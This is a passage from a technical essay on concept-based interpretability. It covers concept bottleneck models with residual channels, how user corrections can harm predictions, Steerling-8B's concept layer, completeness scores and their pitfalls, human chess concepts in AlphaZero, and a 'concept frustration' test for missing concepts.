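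In the bird results, the true labels of the 22 concepts were enough to identify 84.9 per cent of the birds, but the strict model identified only 47.9 per cent. Much of its error therefore came from misreading the named concepts in the photographs. Removing concepts makes those mistakes more harmful, because fewer correct values remain to outweigh a wrong one. So the improvement from a residual channel doesn't measure the value of unnamed concepts alone, since the channel may also help the model recover named ones that it failed to detect.

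The model of Marcou and colleagues has a further feature, which updates the residual units when a user corrects a concept. It learns how the named and residual values vary together, then shifts the residual values by the amount that the correction would lead one to expect. For one concept and one residual unit, the rule is

shift in residual = (covariance / variance of the concept) × correction

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept's raw value by 2 raises the residual by 1. In the four-species example, wing colour and tail posture are unrelated, so the covariance should be zero and correcting wing colour should not affect tail posture. When two features are related, such as breast colour and underpart colour, correcting one should also change the other.

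### Named and discovered concepts in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces an 8-billion-parameter language model that applies these ideas to text. The model has about 33,000 known concepts, for which the company supplied labels, about 100,000 slots for "discovered" concepts that it learns without labels, and a residual for whatever remains.

Naming the known concepts was a large project in itself. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a pipeline that extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into the 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to apply them to more than a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains how the layer works. The model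 expresses its activations as amounts of different concepts, rebuilds the activations from those amounts, and only then scores the possible words. Because these steps are linear, each score is an exact sum:

score of a word = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

On text held back from training, known and discovered concepts together made up over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token, and the residual made up the rest. The announcement doesn't split this figure between the two kinds of concept. Known concepts could account for 80 percentage points of it or only 4, and people could explain far more of the model's output in the first case.

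Guide Labs also removed the residual and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which is good evidence that the model does not depend heavily on the residual for those tasks. But the discovered slots outnumber the known ones by about three to one, and any of them could contain an unnamed concept. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 discovered slots, or about one in every 2,000. People would have to examine many more, and check their interpretations on new text, to find out how many concepts still lack a name after someone has looked at them.

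The sum is arithmetically exact, but this does not guarantee that each label is accurate. Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 0.962, so its values track the labels closely. However, the "buff wing" unit in the four-species example would have an AUC of 1 and still carry information about the tail. Separating the known and discovered parts during training does not entirely solve this. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier design that pushes the two kinds of concept towards directions at right angles, but such directions can still tend to be active on the same text.

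The design seems to reduce performance only slightly. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounts for 4 per cent of the model's parameters, and that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that in larger models, more of each prediction went through concepts and less through the residual. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the growing share belongs to concepts that people can name.

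### Robots with unfamiliar feet

Users can correct a concept only if it is in the layer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they knew exactly what was missing. Their models had to classify pictures of cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents", using a known rule about body parts. Part of the rule is whether the feet are pointed or flat. There are five types of pointed foot and five types of flat foot, but the training pictures included only six of the ten types.

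One group of models had the right concepts, including foot shape. Another had the concepts that annotators would plausibly list from the training pictures, with a separate concept for each of the six foot types in those pictures. In the test, 40 per cent of the robots had one of four foot types that were not in the training pictures. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so the layer cannot represent whether their feet are pointed.

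Correcting the concepts could not solve this. With every listed concept set to its true value, the standard bottleneck model correctly classified 92 per cent of the robots with familiar feet but only 77 per cent of those with unfamiliar feet. A model with the right concepts scored 93 per cent on familiar feet and 91 per cent on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary network without a concept layer scored 88 per cent overall, and no model with the incomplete set beat that, even with all its concepts corrected.

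| Accuracy | Right concepts, before | Right concepts, all corrected | Incomplete set, before | Incomplete set, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic model | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based model | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

The last three designs failed even though they can pass along information beyond the listed concepts, which might have made up for the missing one. Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause. In the probabilistic model, correcting a concept replaces information from the picture with a fixed list of numbers for "present" or "absent". For a concept the model had never learned to detect, the two lists were nearly identical, so the correction removed information and added almost none. The energy-based model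 uses one encoding of the picture for both the concepts and the answer. Retraining it without the concepts made it 8 percentage points more accurate, so learning the incomplete set had damaged the encoding.

The concept embeddings failed differently. They contained information about whether a foot was pointed, but not in a form that carried over from one type of foot to another, so if a concept is a reusable unit of knowledge, the model did not have the concept of a pointed foot. A probe trained on the embeddings of robots with the unfamiliar feet was 99 per cent accurate at telling whether those feet were pointed. A probe trained on the familiar feet, which is closer to what the model had to learn from, was between 30 and 90 per cent accurate on the unfamiliar ones. A score of 30 per cent is worse than guessing, so this probe sometimes got the shape the wrong way round.

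The benchmark shows what happens when a layer lacks a concept that the task needs. People have words for pointed and flat feet, so the annotators could repair this concept set by adding one entry. If the missing concept had no name, the effect should be the same, but nobody would know what to add.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Confirming a correct label can make a leaky model less accurate. When a user says that a concept is present, the usual procedure, as Almudévar and colleagues describe it, sets the unit to the 95th percentile of its normal values, which is 0.74 in the four-species example. A user looking at species B sees "buff wing: 0.71" and correctly confirms it. The value rises to 0.74 and the model changes its answer from B to A. If the user correctly confirmed the wing colour of every buff-winged bird, accuracy on those birds would fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

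Skirzyński and colleagues found something similar in models whose concept labels came from an automatic system. Setting every concept to its true value reduced the standard model's accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they instead rounded the model's own concept values to yes or no, which changed none of its labels. They conclude that the models relied on leakage, which is extra information carried in the exact concept values, and that rounding destroyed it.

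This test is useful because nobody needs to know what is leaking to run it, but it may overstate the problem. A value of 0.71 can also mean that the model assigns a 71 per cent probability to the wing being buff, perhaps because a branch hides half of it. That uncertainty is legitimate information about the named concept, and rounding removes it too. Repeating the test on pictures that show the concepts clearly would help to separate the two effects.

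A residual channel avoids some of this harm, since correcting the wing leaves the record of the tail intact. But the channel can also make corrections pointless. When Marcou and colleagues increased their residual from 20 units to 500, correcting more and more of the 22 bird concepts hardly changed the accuracy. The model evidently had enough information from the residual to identify the birds without those concepts.

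A training method that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed restored the effect of corrections. During training, it sets all the named concepts to their true values and penalises the model if its answer is then wrong, so the model learns to rely on the named units when a user has corrected them. Trained this way, the model responded strongly to corrections whether it had 20 or 500 residual units. The version with 20 exceeded 90 per cent accuracy once all 22 concepts were correct, compared with the 84.9 per cent possible from the true labels alone.

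Responding well to corrections doesn't prove that a unit represents the concept it is labeled with. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the same method to an ordinary network. He assigned 22 of its units to bird concepts, one each, but did not train them to match the concept labels. The network learned to answer well when someone overwrote those units with the true values. Without overwriting, the units matched their concepts with an average AUC of about 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the models trained on concept labels.

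The training method also covers only the case in which a user corrects everything. A person using a model with 50 concepts will more likely correct three or four. Verghese and colleagues studied what happens along the way. They define the harm of correcting a subset S of the concepts as

harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

A positive value means that the true labels made the predictions worse. The CUB experiment used 80 incomplete sets of 50 concepts each, with the concepts corrected in 512 random orders. Without special training, the loss was on average 0.0198 higher after all 50 corrections than before the first. With training for fully corrected concepts, the loss instead fell slightly, by 0.0019. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the predictions were still worse at some point than if the user had corrected nothing.

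Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 per cent, and the average size of the worst harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78 per cent. Harm was more common in concept sets that left more of the task unexplained. In artificial data, where the researchers controlled how much the answer depended on concepts outside the layer, greater dependence also led to more harmful orders.

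One likely reason is that a correction can produce a combination absent from the model's training data. Suppose that species A lives in shade, where the wing unit fails to detect its buff colour, and that the residual channel registers the shade. The model learns that "no buff wing, in shade" means species A. A user who corrects the wing creates "buff wing, in shade", which the model was never trained to classify. This can also happen with a complete set of concepts, if a user corrects the colour of the breast but not the related colour of the underparts. An incomplete set makes it more likely, because the model has to rely on a channel that the user cannot correct.

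These results bear on Espinosa Zarlenga's idea of benign leakage, which has two conditions. The residual must hold everything relevant that the named concepts leave out, and the information about each named concept must stay in its own unit. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first comes arbitrarily close to holding. The proof measures harm by squared error, which has no upper limit, so it does not imply that a classifier's accuracy would collapse. Espinosa Zarlenga had also already written in the earlier paper that benign leakage alone cannot ensure that corrections work, since the species predictor must also use the information properly.

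The 91.2 per cent figure counts any increase in the average loss, however slight, and the worst increases were small. Some increases may also come from the original crowdworker labels used in the experiment, since some of the "corrections" were probably mistakes. But an average over the whole dataset can hide a large increase in loss for a few species if the same correction lowers it for the others. A birder who corrects the model's description of a rare warbler's wing needs to know how that correction affects predictions for warblers. The species to check are those that differ mainly in something the layer does not name.

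## Can completeness scores detect an unnamed concept?

A completeness score measures how much of a model's accuracy a given set of concepts can recover. A low score may mean that the concept layer leaves out something important, but it can have other causes. A model can also depend heavily on an unnamed concept while its named ones score close to 1.

### How the score works

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed the score for trained networks in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. An image classifier, for example, can be split at one layer. The part before the split turns a picture x into activations, and the part after it, h, turns those activations into a probability for each possible answer. Each of m concept vectors gives a direction in activation space. The researchers measure how strongly the activations point along each direction, set weak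 matches to zero, and call the results the picture's concept scores, v(x). For large pictures, they do this patch by patch. They then discard all other information about the picture.

To find out whether v(x) is enough, the researchers train a small network, g, that turns the concept scores back into a full set of activations. These go into h, which stays frozen. If h still gives the right answers, the concept scores must have kept the information it needed. The completeness score is

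completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_concepts is the best accuracy any choice of g can achieve, A_model is the accuracy of the original network, and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. If the concepts recover 86 per cent accuracy, the model gets 95 per cent and guessing gets 50 per cent, the score is 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.80.

In the experiments, g had a single hidden layer of 500 units. Training adjusts its settings, one example or small batch at a time, so that h gives the correct answer a higher probability. Yeh and colleagues could have trained a new classifier on the concept scores instead, but keeping h makes the result depend on the model they want to explain and takes less computing. The formula uses the best possible g, which training may not find, so a reported score can be too low. It can also exceed 1, because g learns from the true answers and may correct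 some of the network's mistakes.

The choice of A_chance can greatly change a completeness score. Suppose 90 per cent of the patients in a screening programme are healthy and the model is right 95 per cent of the time. A mapping that ignores the concepts and always answers "healthy" is right 90 per cent of the time. If A_chance is 50 per cent, a worthless set of concepts scores 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. If A_chance is instead 90 per cent, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, the same set scores 0.

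Yeh and colleagues use a small puzzle to explain why one should score concepts as a set. Each of m concepts is present half the time, independently of the others, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess, so the score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. A set can therefore score 0 even when it includes nearly every concept the task needs.

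### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues also used the score to search for concepts. Their method adjusts the concept vectors and g together to recover as much accuracy as possible. It also rewards vectors that closely match some patches of the pictures and differ from one another.

They first tested the method on artificial pictures that contained up to 15 kinds of shape, of which five determined the correct answers. For each vector the method found, participants looked at the ten best-matching patches and picked the shape they had in common from a list of all 15. With the new method, participants identified all five relevant shapes on average, compared with 3.9 for principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the main directions of variation, and 3.0 for an older method that groups similar patches. The new method also had the highest completeness, but it was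 designed to maximise that, so the participants' answers are better evidence. Every relevant concept was on the list, so the experiment could not show what happens when a network needs a concept that has no name.

The second test used a network that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90 per cent accuracy. The method found 53 distinct concepts and again scored higher on completeness than the alternatives. One concept was an oval head with large, round, black eyes, which rabbits, squirrels and weasels share. Another was grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Others seemed to represent sky or sea, or a grey surface like asphalt. Like the forest paths behind the cuckoos, these backgrounds raise the completeness score because they help classify the test photographs.

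In the third test, a network sorted film reviews into positive and negative, also with 90 per cent accuracy. Just four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97, which means they recovered an accuracy of about 88.8 per cent if guessing gets half the reviews right. One concept responded to direct attacks on the film, another to milder complaints, a third mostly to remarks about the plot, and the fourth to words such as "excellent" and "hilarious".

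These concepts are easy to understand, but they come close to restating the answer. A single concept called "positive review" could score 1 by matching the network's output without explaining how the network recognises a positive review. The score therefore does not penalise a concept set whose familiar labels leave the network's computation unexplained.

Yeh and colleagues also divided the score among the four concepts, using a method they call ConceptSHAP. It adds the concepts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one increases the score. In the puzzle with two concepts, whichever comes second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. The film concepts got 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. In theory these shares should add up to the total score of 0.97, but they add up to 0.90, and Yeh and colleagues don't explain the difference. ConceptSHAP divides the score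 only among the concepts in the set, so an omitted concept gets no share, however much the network depends on it.

### High scores that hide an omission

Imagine a network that separates two equally common bird species perfectly, using only a tail posture that birders have no word for. The concept set contains only "buff wing". In the test photographs, the named and unnamed concepts agree 95 per cent of the time, because most birds with the posture also have buff wings. Someone who knows only the wing colour can then identify 95 per cent of the birds, and the completeness score is

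(0.95 − 0.50) / (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.90

The network does not use wing colour, and the concept it does use is missing from the set. If the researchers test it on birds from a region where wing colour and tail posture are unrelated, agreement falls to 50 per cent and the score to 0, although the network has not changed.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derived a general formula for the case of one yes-or-no concept and two possible answers. When both are evenly balanced and the model is perfect, it reduces to

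completeness = |2q − 1|

where q is the share of cases in which the concept agrees with the answer. A concept that agrees only 5 per cent of the time also scores 0.90, because g can simply reverse it. Feng and colleagues point out that completeness measures whether concepts are sufficient to work out the answer, not whether they are necessary for it. Nor does the score test whether the network uses them. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) accordingly lists completeness separately from causality, which researchers usually check by adding or removing a concept and observing the prediction.

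An omission can also have little effect on the score, because the score averages over all the photographs. Suppose the named concepts are enough for 98 per cent of the photographs, and the remaining 2 per cent depend on the tail. Even if the concepts give the wrong species for all of those, the score is 0.96. Yeh and colleagues also define a score for each class, which would reveal the omission if all the difficult birds belonged to one species, but would help less if they were spread across many.

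Leakage can raise the completeness score to 1. In the earlier example with four species, a strict yes or no for "buff wing" gives 50 per cent accuracy and guessing gives 25 per cent, so the score is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. But if the unit's exact value also carries information about the tail, g can use it to identify every bird, and the score becomes 1.0. The named concept then appears complete because its value contains the unnamed one. Calculating the score with both exact and rounded values would help expose the leakage.

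### Complete sets of meaningless directions

Even without leakage, a high score does not show that the individual directions mean anything. Let w be 1 if a bird has a buff wing and 0 if not, and let b do the same for a hooked beak. Now replace this pair of numbers with their sum and difference:

s = w + b and d = w − b

The original values are w = (s + d)/2 and b = (s − d)/2. A sufficiently flexible g can calculate them from s and d, so both pairs have the same completeness. But photographs with d = 0 would include some birds with both features and some with neither, and a person looking at them would struggle to say what the birds had in common.

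PCA produces mixtures like this because it picks directions that preserve variation, whether or not they mean anything to a person. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the first m principal components are the best set of m concepts on a version of the score that uses squared error instead of accuracy. They assume that the network already gives the right answer with complete certainty, that h preserves the distances between activations, and that g is linear. They call these conditions extremely stringent and do not expect them to hold in general. In their own experiment, PCA's concepts scored lower on completeness than those from their method, and one component matched patches that all contained two different shapes.

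Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a broader result that does not need those conditions. They treat a set of discovered concepts as an autoencoder, which converts the activations into concept values and then rebuilds them. They compare three errors:

smallest possible error from the concepts ≤ error after rebuilding ≤ L × reconstruction error

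The smallest possible error is the distance between the model's outputs and the best possible prediction of them from the concept values. The middle term is the error when the rebuilt activations go through the rest of the original network. L limits how much a change in the activations can change the output. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.05, the outputs can differ by at most 0.10, measured as a root-mean-square average over the inputs.

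A concept set that rebuilds the activations perfectly is complete, whatever its directions mean. PCA does this if it keeps as many components as the layer has units. So does any method that splits the activations into named parts and a remainder, if the remainder counts as a concept. The completeness score for the full set then doesn't measure how much the named parts contribute.

Kůr and colleagues tested the inequality on an image classifier, with concepts from PCA, sparse autoencoders and three other methods. It held every time, but the error after rebuilding was about a quarter to a tenth of the limit, largely because the reconstruction errors tended to be in directions that barely affected the classifier's answer. A mediocre reconstruction can therefore preserve the predictions well. They state that their guarantees do not establish whether people can understand the concepts. They also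 cite SAEBench, a benchmark of sparse autoencoders whose results showed that better scores on indirect measures need not make the autoencoders more useful for interpretability.

Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set found without human labels is very complete but its concepts make no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. A researcher could extend this idea by scoring the whole set and then only the concepts that people can interpret. If the score fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the uninterpreted concepts would be contributing something that the others could not replace. But the uninterpreted directions might be mixtures of familiar concepts, as in the example with s and d. Before treating them as new, the researcher would have to look for combinations of them that people can recognise.

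### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low score may mean that the set lacks a concept or that the network measured the right concepts badly. With the reduced set of 22 bird concepts, for example, the strict model lost much of its accuracy because it misidentified concepts in the photographs, so its score would greatly overstate how much the named concepts leave out. Replacing the measured values with true labels, where they exist, can separate the two causes, although labels assigned by species may make the concepts seem more complete than they are.

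The mapping may also be too weak. Take the puzzle with two concepts, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is present, and suppose that the set contains both. A weighted sum with a cut-off can get at most three of the four combinations right. If everything after the concepts has this form, a complete set scores only

(0.75 − 0.50) / (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.50

A more flexible mapping would fix this, but it could also exploit more leakage. In the extreme case, a single number with enough decimal places could encode an entire photograph, and an unrestricted mapping could decode it. Kůr and colleagues define the smallest possible error over all mappings, so in theory that number would count as complete. In their experiments, trained mappings reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent compared with rebuilding the activations, so the extra flexibility made little practical difference.

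Scores for several mappings, from a weighted sum to a large network, would be more informative than a score for one. If the score rises steeply as the mapping becomes more flexible, the concepts probably combine in complicated ways or their values carry extra information. If it stays low, a missing concept becomes more plausible, although poor measurement could also be the cause.

Small test sets add more uncertainty. If the 86 per cent in the first example came from 200 photographs, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The score of 0.80 could then plausibly range from 0.69 to 0.91, even if A_model were known exactly. A researcher who added a concept and saw the score rise from 0.80 to 0.84 should therefore be cautious about claiming to have found the missing concept.

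Even if the gap is real, we can't tell from its size what is causing it. A network with a completeness of 0.80 might be using the tail posture, a wing marking that nobody put on the form, or traces of the photographer's lens. Any of these could produce the same score, though a birder would draw very different conclusions from each.

### Whose answers should the concepts recover?

Yeh and colleagues present completeness as a measure of how well concepts explain a model, but their formula compares the recovered answers with the true ones. The two can come apart. Suppose that a model chooses between two answers and is wrong on 10 per cent of cases, while the version that uses only the concepts is wrong on a different 10 per cent. Both are 90 per cent accurate, so the completeness is 1.0. Yet they disagree on 20 per cent of cases. With the model's own answers as the yardstick, the score is only

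(0.80 − 0.50) / (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.60

Feng and colleagues therefore replace the true labels with the model's outputs. In their example, someone wants to know how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions, so whether the applicant later repays the loan is irrelevant. Kůr and colleagues also use the model's outputs, and compare the numerical values as well as the final choice. This can reveal that the concepts reproduce the model's choice but not its confidence.

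The choice matters even more when a model outperforms people. If experts supply the "true" answers, the model loses points wherever it is right and they are wrong. Imagine a balanced yes-or-no task in which experts are right 90 per cent of the time and the model 98 per cent, with unrelated mistakes. The model agrees with the experts on 88.4 per cent of cases. A set of familiar concepts that reproduced every expert answer would then score

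(1.00 − 0.50) / (0.884 − 0.50) = 1.30

The set of concepts scores as more than complete even though it lacks whatever makes the model better than the experts. Some tasks avoid this problem because the correct answer comes from a source other than the experts. For example, a patient's record can confirm the sex that a model predicts from an image of the retina. In chess, the rules determine who won, but the result of one game is a noisy measure of how good a position was midway through it.

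The model's own outputs are available for every position, but they include its mistakes and arbitrary preferences. McGrath and colleagues found such preferences in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening in which Black has two replies that many players consider equally good. Of the four AlphaZero networks they trained, two gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and two strongly preferred the other. A concept set that correctly explained why both replies were good would still fail to predict which one a particular network favoured, which would lower the set's completeness score even though no chess knowledge was missing.

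### How much of AlphaZero can human concepts explain?

McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to recover human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. In a second study, they used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. Only the second study resembles a completeness test.

The probes covered 116 concepts that the researchers had programmed themselves, along with those that Stockfish 8 uses to judge positions. These ranged from whether a player has two bishops to a score for king safety. The researchers sampled positions from 100,000 human games and tested each probe on 30,000 positions not used to train it. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of the million-step training run.

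For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps, after which their accuracy rose quickly through the first ten or so layers and then levelled off or fell. Later in training, the probes predicted many of the concepts accurately, though not perfectly. But AlphaZero could encode nearly all of these concepts even if they made up only a small part of what it knows, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show that human concepts explain most of its knowledge.

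A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret. A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. It can also do badly because AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate the same thing differently. For example, AlphaZero might represent king safety in its own way and evaluate it more accurately than Stockfish does, in which case a perfect match with Stockfish would be a bad sign.

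For the second study, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict v, the network's estimate of the result before any search. They began with the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the weights that best predicted v were close to the piece values that people use. The researchers then turned to six broader concepts from Stockfish, namely material, piece imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats:

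predicted v = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The tanh function maps the total to a value between −1 and 1, the same range as v. A concept's weight shows how much it contributes to the prediction when the other five are also available.

None of the six helped at the start of training. Material and space had detectable weights after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility appeared after 8,000 steps but grew substantially only from about 32,000. Piece imbalance gained a small weight around the same time and soon lost nearly all of it.

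Before seeing the other results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between versions of the network from different stages of training and described a similar order. He thought the network had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 training steps and a solid grasp at 32,000. He attributed much of the later improvement to king safety, and found the version at 128,000 steps much better at telling which attacks would succeed.

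These results are good evidence that AlphaZero's evaluations came to depend on things closely related to human concepts, or at least to vary with them. But McGrath and colleagues report the weights but not how closely the six concepts together predicted v, so the study gives no completeness score. Even a precise score would be hard to interpret, because the formula adds up the concepts and does not let one change the importance of another. In chess, an exposed king matters more while the opponent still has a queen. Part of any gap between the formula's predictions and v could therefore come from familiar concepts that combine in ways the formula cannot represent.

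Part of it could also come from looking ahead. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score. In 12 positions, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate such captures because its search may stop halfway through the exchange. Stockfish searches further in these situations, so its evaluation function does not need to. The errors had a clear pattern, but any chess player would understand the explanation.

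The later layers are a more promising place to look for new concepts. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that finds recurring patterns in activations without human labels, and they could not explain most of the patterns it found in those layers. They concluded that their concepts mainly described the work of the earlier layers. This gap led Schut and colleagues to search for new concepts and teach them to grandmasters. But an unexplained pattern in a late layer might instead be part of the computation that chooses a move, or a familiar concept in a form the researchers did not recognise.

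A completeness test aimed at AlphaZero's superhuman knowledge would be more revealing in positions where AlphaZero and strong human players disagree. In most positions from human games, the number of pieces on each side probably accounts for much of the evaluation, so a few basic concepts might score well. Researchers could also use the same concepts and mapping to predict the evaluations of a network trained to imitate human players. If the concepts failed to predict as much of that network's evaluations as of AlphaZero's, there would be little reason to attribute the failure on AlphaZero to concepts that people lack. A much larger failure on AlphaZero would be stronger evidence of such concepts, provided that the two networks' evaluations were equally consistent from one training run to the next.

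## Can a test show which concept is missing?

A completeness score can reveal a gap but can't identify the missing concept. That requires a test that points to a particular structure in the network. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that conflict with how the named concepts relate to one another. Another approach is to search sparse autoencoders for features that nobody can explain. Both approaches can produce candidates, but neither has yet been shown to find a concept the researchers did not already know.

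### Two poles and a missing dimension

Imagine a traveller on the equator who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles, each about 10,000 kilometres. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. The traveller then descends 1,000 kilometres and measures both distances along the smaller sphere at that depth. Both have fallen to about 8,400 kilometres, which makes no sense to someone without the concept of depth.

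Parisini and colleagues call a missing concept "frustrating" if it relates to the known ones in a way that contradicts their relationship with each other. The test takes two named concepts, r and l, from a concept bottleneck model and one feature, j, from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. Each corresponds to a direction in activation space. Z is the similarity between the two named directions, and S is the similarity between a named direction and the feature. The three are frustrated if

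sign(Z between r and l) ≠ sign(S between r and j × S between l and j)

The two polar distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth opposes both, so the product on the right is positive, and the signs differ. The score for each pair of named concepts is the largest product, ignoring sign, among the features that conflict with the pair. Similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 would give a product of 0.30. If no feature conflicts, the score is zero.

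"Contradiction" is a strong word for this pattern, since three arrows can all point away from each other when they are 120 degrees apart. The test identifies a relationship that would surprise someone who knew only the two named concepts.

### Similarity that depends on the task

A sparse autoencoder describes everything in a layer's activations, including much that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose a layer has two numbers and only the first affects the answer. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary similarity is 0. But both change the answer in the same way, so for this task their similarity should be 1.

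To measure similarity this way, Parisini and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on the same activations. For each input, g lists how strongly a small change in each activation would change the classifier's raw score, and p is the probability it gives to "yes". They then calculate

F = average of p(1 − p) · g gᵀ

similarity of q and d = qᵀFd / (√(qᵀFq) · √(dᵀFd))

The factor p(1 − p) gives the most weight to inputs for which the classifier's probability p is near 0.5. The average includes only inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8.

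Without averaging over inputs, the test could never find a conflict. At any single input, a direction either raises or lowers the score, so every similarity is 1 or −1 and the signs are always consistent. A conflict can appear only if the classifier weights the activations differently on different inputs. If the classifier is exactly linear, g is the same everywhere and the frustration score is zero, whatever concept is missing.

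Parisini and colleagues simulated the search for a treasure 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one. The average score was 0.198 for the round Earth and 0.126 for the flat one, a significant difference. With ordinary similarity, the scores were 0.045 and 0.049, which did not differ significantly. Depth has no relation to the polar distances on the flat Earth, yet the score there was well above zero, so a score means little without a comparison. They chose the range from 0.2 to 0.8 because it separated the two worlds best, though other ranges gave similar results.

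The simulated round Earth does not quite match the story either. Its points lie at every depth from the surface to the centre, and both distances are shorter for deeper points. The two distances therefore have a weak positive correlation of about 0.14 over the whole collection. One distance increases as the other decreases only among points at the same depth.

### How much accuracy a missing concept costs

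Parisini and colleagues also derived a formula for the best accuracy possible with the known concepts when others are missing. They assumed that the concepts follow bell-shaped distributions and that the answer is "yes" when a weighted sum of them, plus some noise, is above zero.

Take one known and one unknown concept with equal weights and no noise. Let the known concept have a variance of 1, and let the part of the unknown concept that the known one cannot predict also have a variance of 1. If c is the covariance between the two concepts, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, the formula becomes

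accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan |1 + c|

With both concepts, a model could be right every time. With only the known concept, its accuracy is at most 75 per cent if the two are uncorrelated, about 81 per cent if c is 0.5, and about 65 per cent if c is −0.5. The loss depends on how the missing concept relates to the known one, even though the missing concept matters equally to the task in all three cases.

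Squaring 1 + c shows why:

(1 + c)² = 1 + 2c + c²

In the total 1 + 2c + c², the 1 is the known concept's own signal. The 2c is positive if the unknown concept tends to push the answer in the same direction as the known one, and negative if it tends to push the other way. The c² is the information the known concept gives about the unknown one. When c is −0.5, the total falls from 1 to 0.25. When c is −1, it falls to zero, and the known concept is no better than guessing.

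If c is lower still, accuracy recovers, to about 85 per cent at c = −3, but the best rule now treats the known concept as evidence for "no". Someone reading the model's weights would conclude that the concept counts against "yes", although its own effect is to favour that answer.

Omitting an uncorrelated concept still loses 25 percentage points in this example. But the frustration test could miss such a concept entirely, because the concept has no relationship with the named concepts that a sign test could find contradictory. Tail posture in the earlier example with four bird species is a concept of this kind, because it is unrelated to wing colour.

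### Experiments with concepts left out

Parisini and colleagues then trained models on 600 synthetic datasets. Each dataset had 50 concepts, and the bottleneck model included between 10 and 40 of them. The missing concepts were independent of the included ones, consistent with the relationships among them, or in conflict with those relationships.

| Average result | Independent | Consistent | Frustrated |
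|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ordinary network | 93.5% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy of bottleneck model | 78.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Frustration score, weighted by task | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Frustration score, ordinary similarity | 0.0076 | 0.0074 | 0.0080 |

The bottleneck model was least accurate in the frustrated setting, while the ordinary network did equally well in all three. But most of the bottleneck model's drop in accuracy also occurred in the consistent setting, so conflict cannot be the main cause. The formula does not explain the drop either. When known and unknown concepts are correlated, the known ones carry more information about the task on average, which should raise the best possible accuracy.

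A more likely explanation is that the models became less accurate on the known concepts. Their average squared error on those concepts rose from 2.1 in the independent setting to 40.9 in the consistent one and 63.7 in the frustrated one. The researchers' method of creating correlations also increased the variance of the unknown concepts, which may have obscured the known ones in the activations.

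The scores are also hard to interpret because the best classifier for these datasets would have a frustration score of zero in all three settings. The activations are noisy weighted sums of the concepts, and the answer depends on another weighted sum, so the best classifier uses the same direction for every input. The differences in the table must therefore come from ways the trained network differs from the best one. They may still be useful in practice, but the theory does not explain why.

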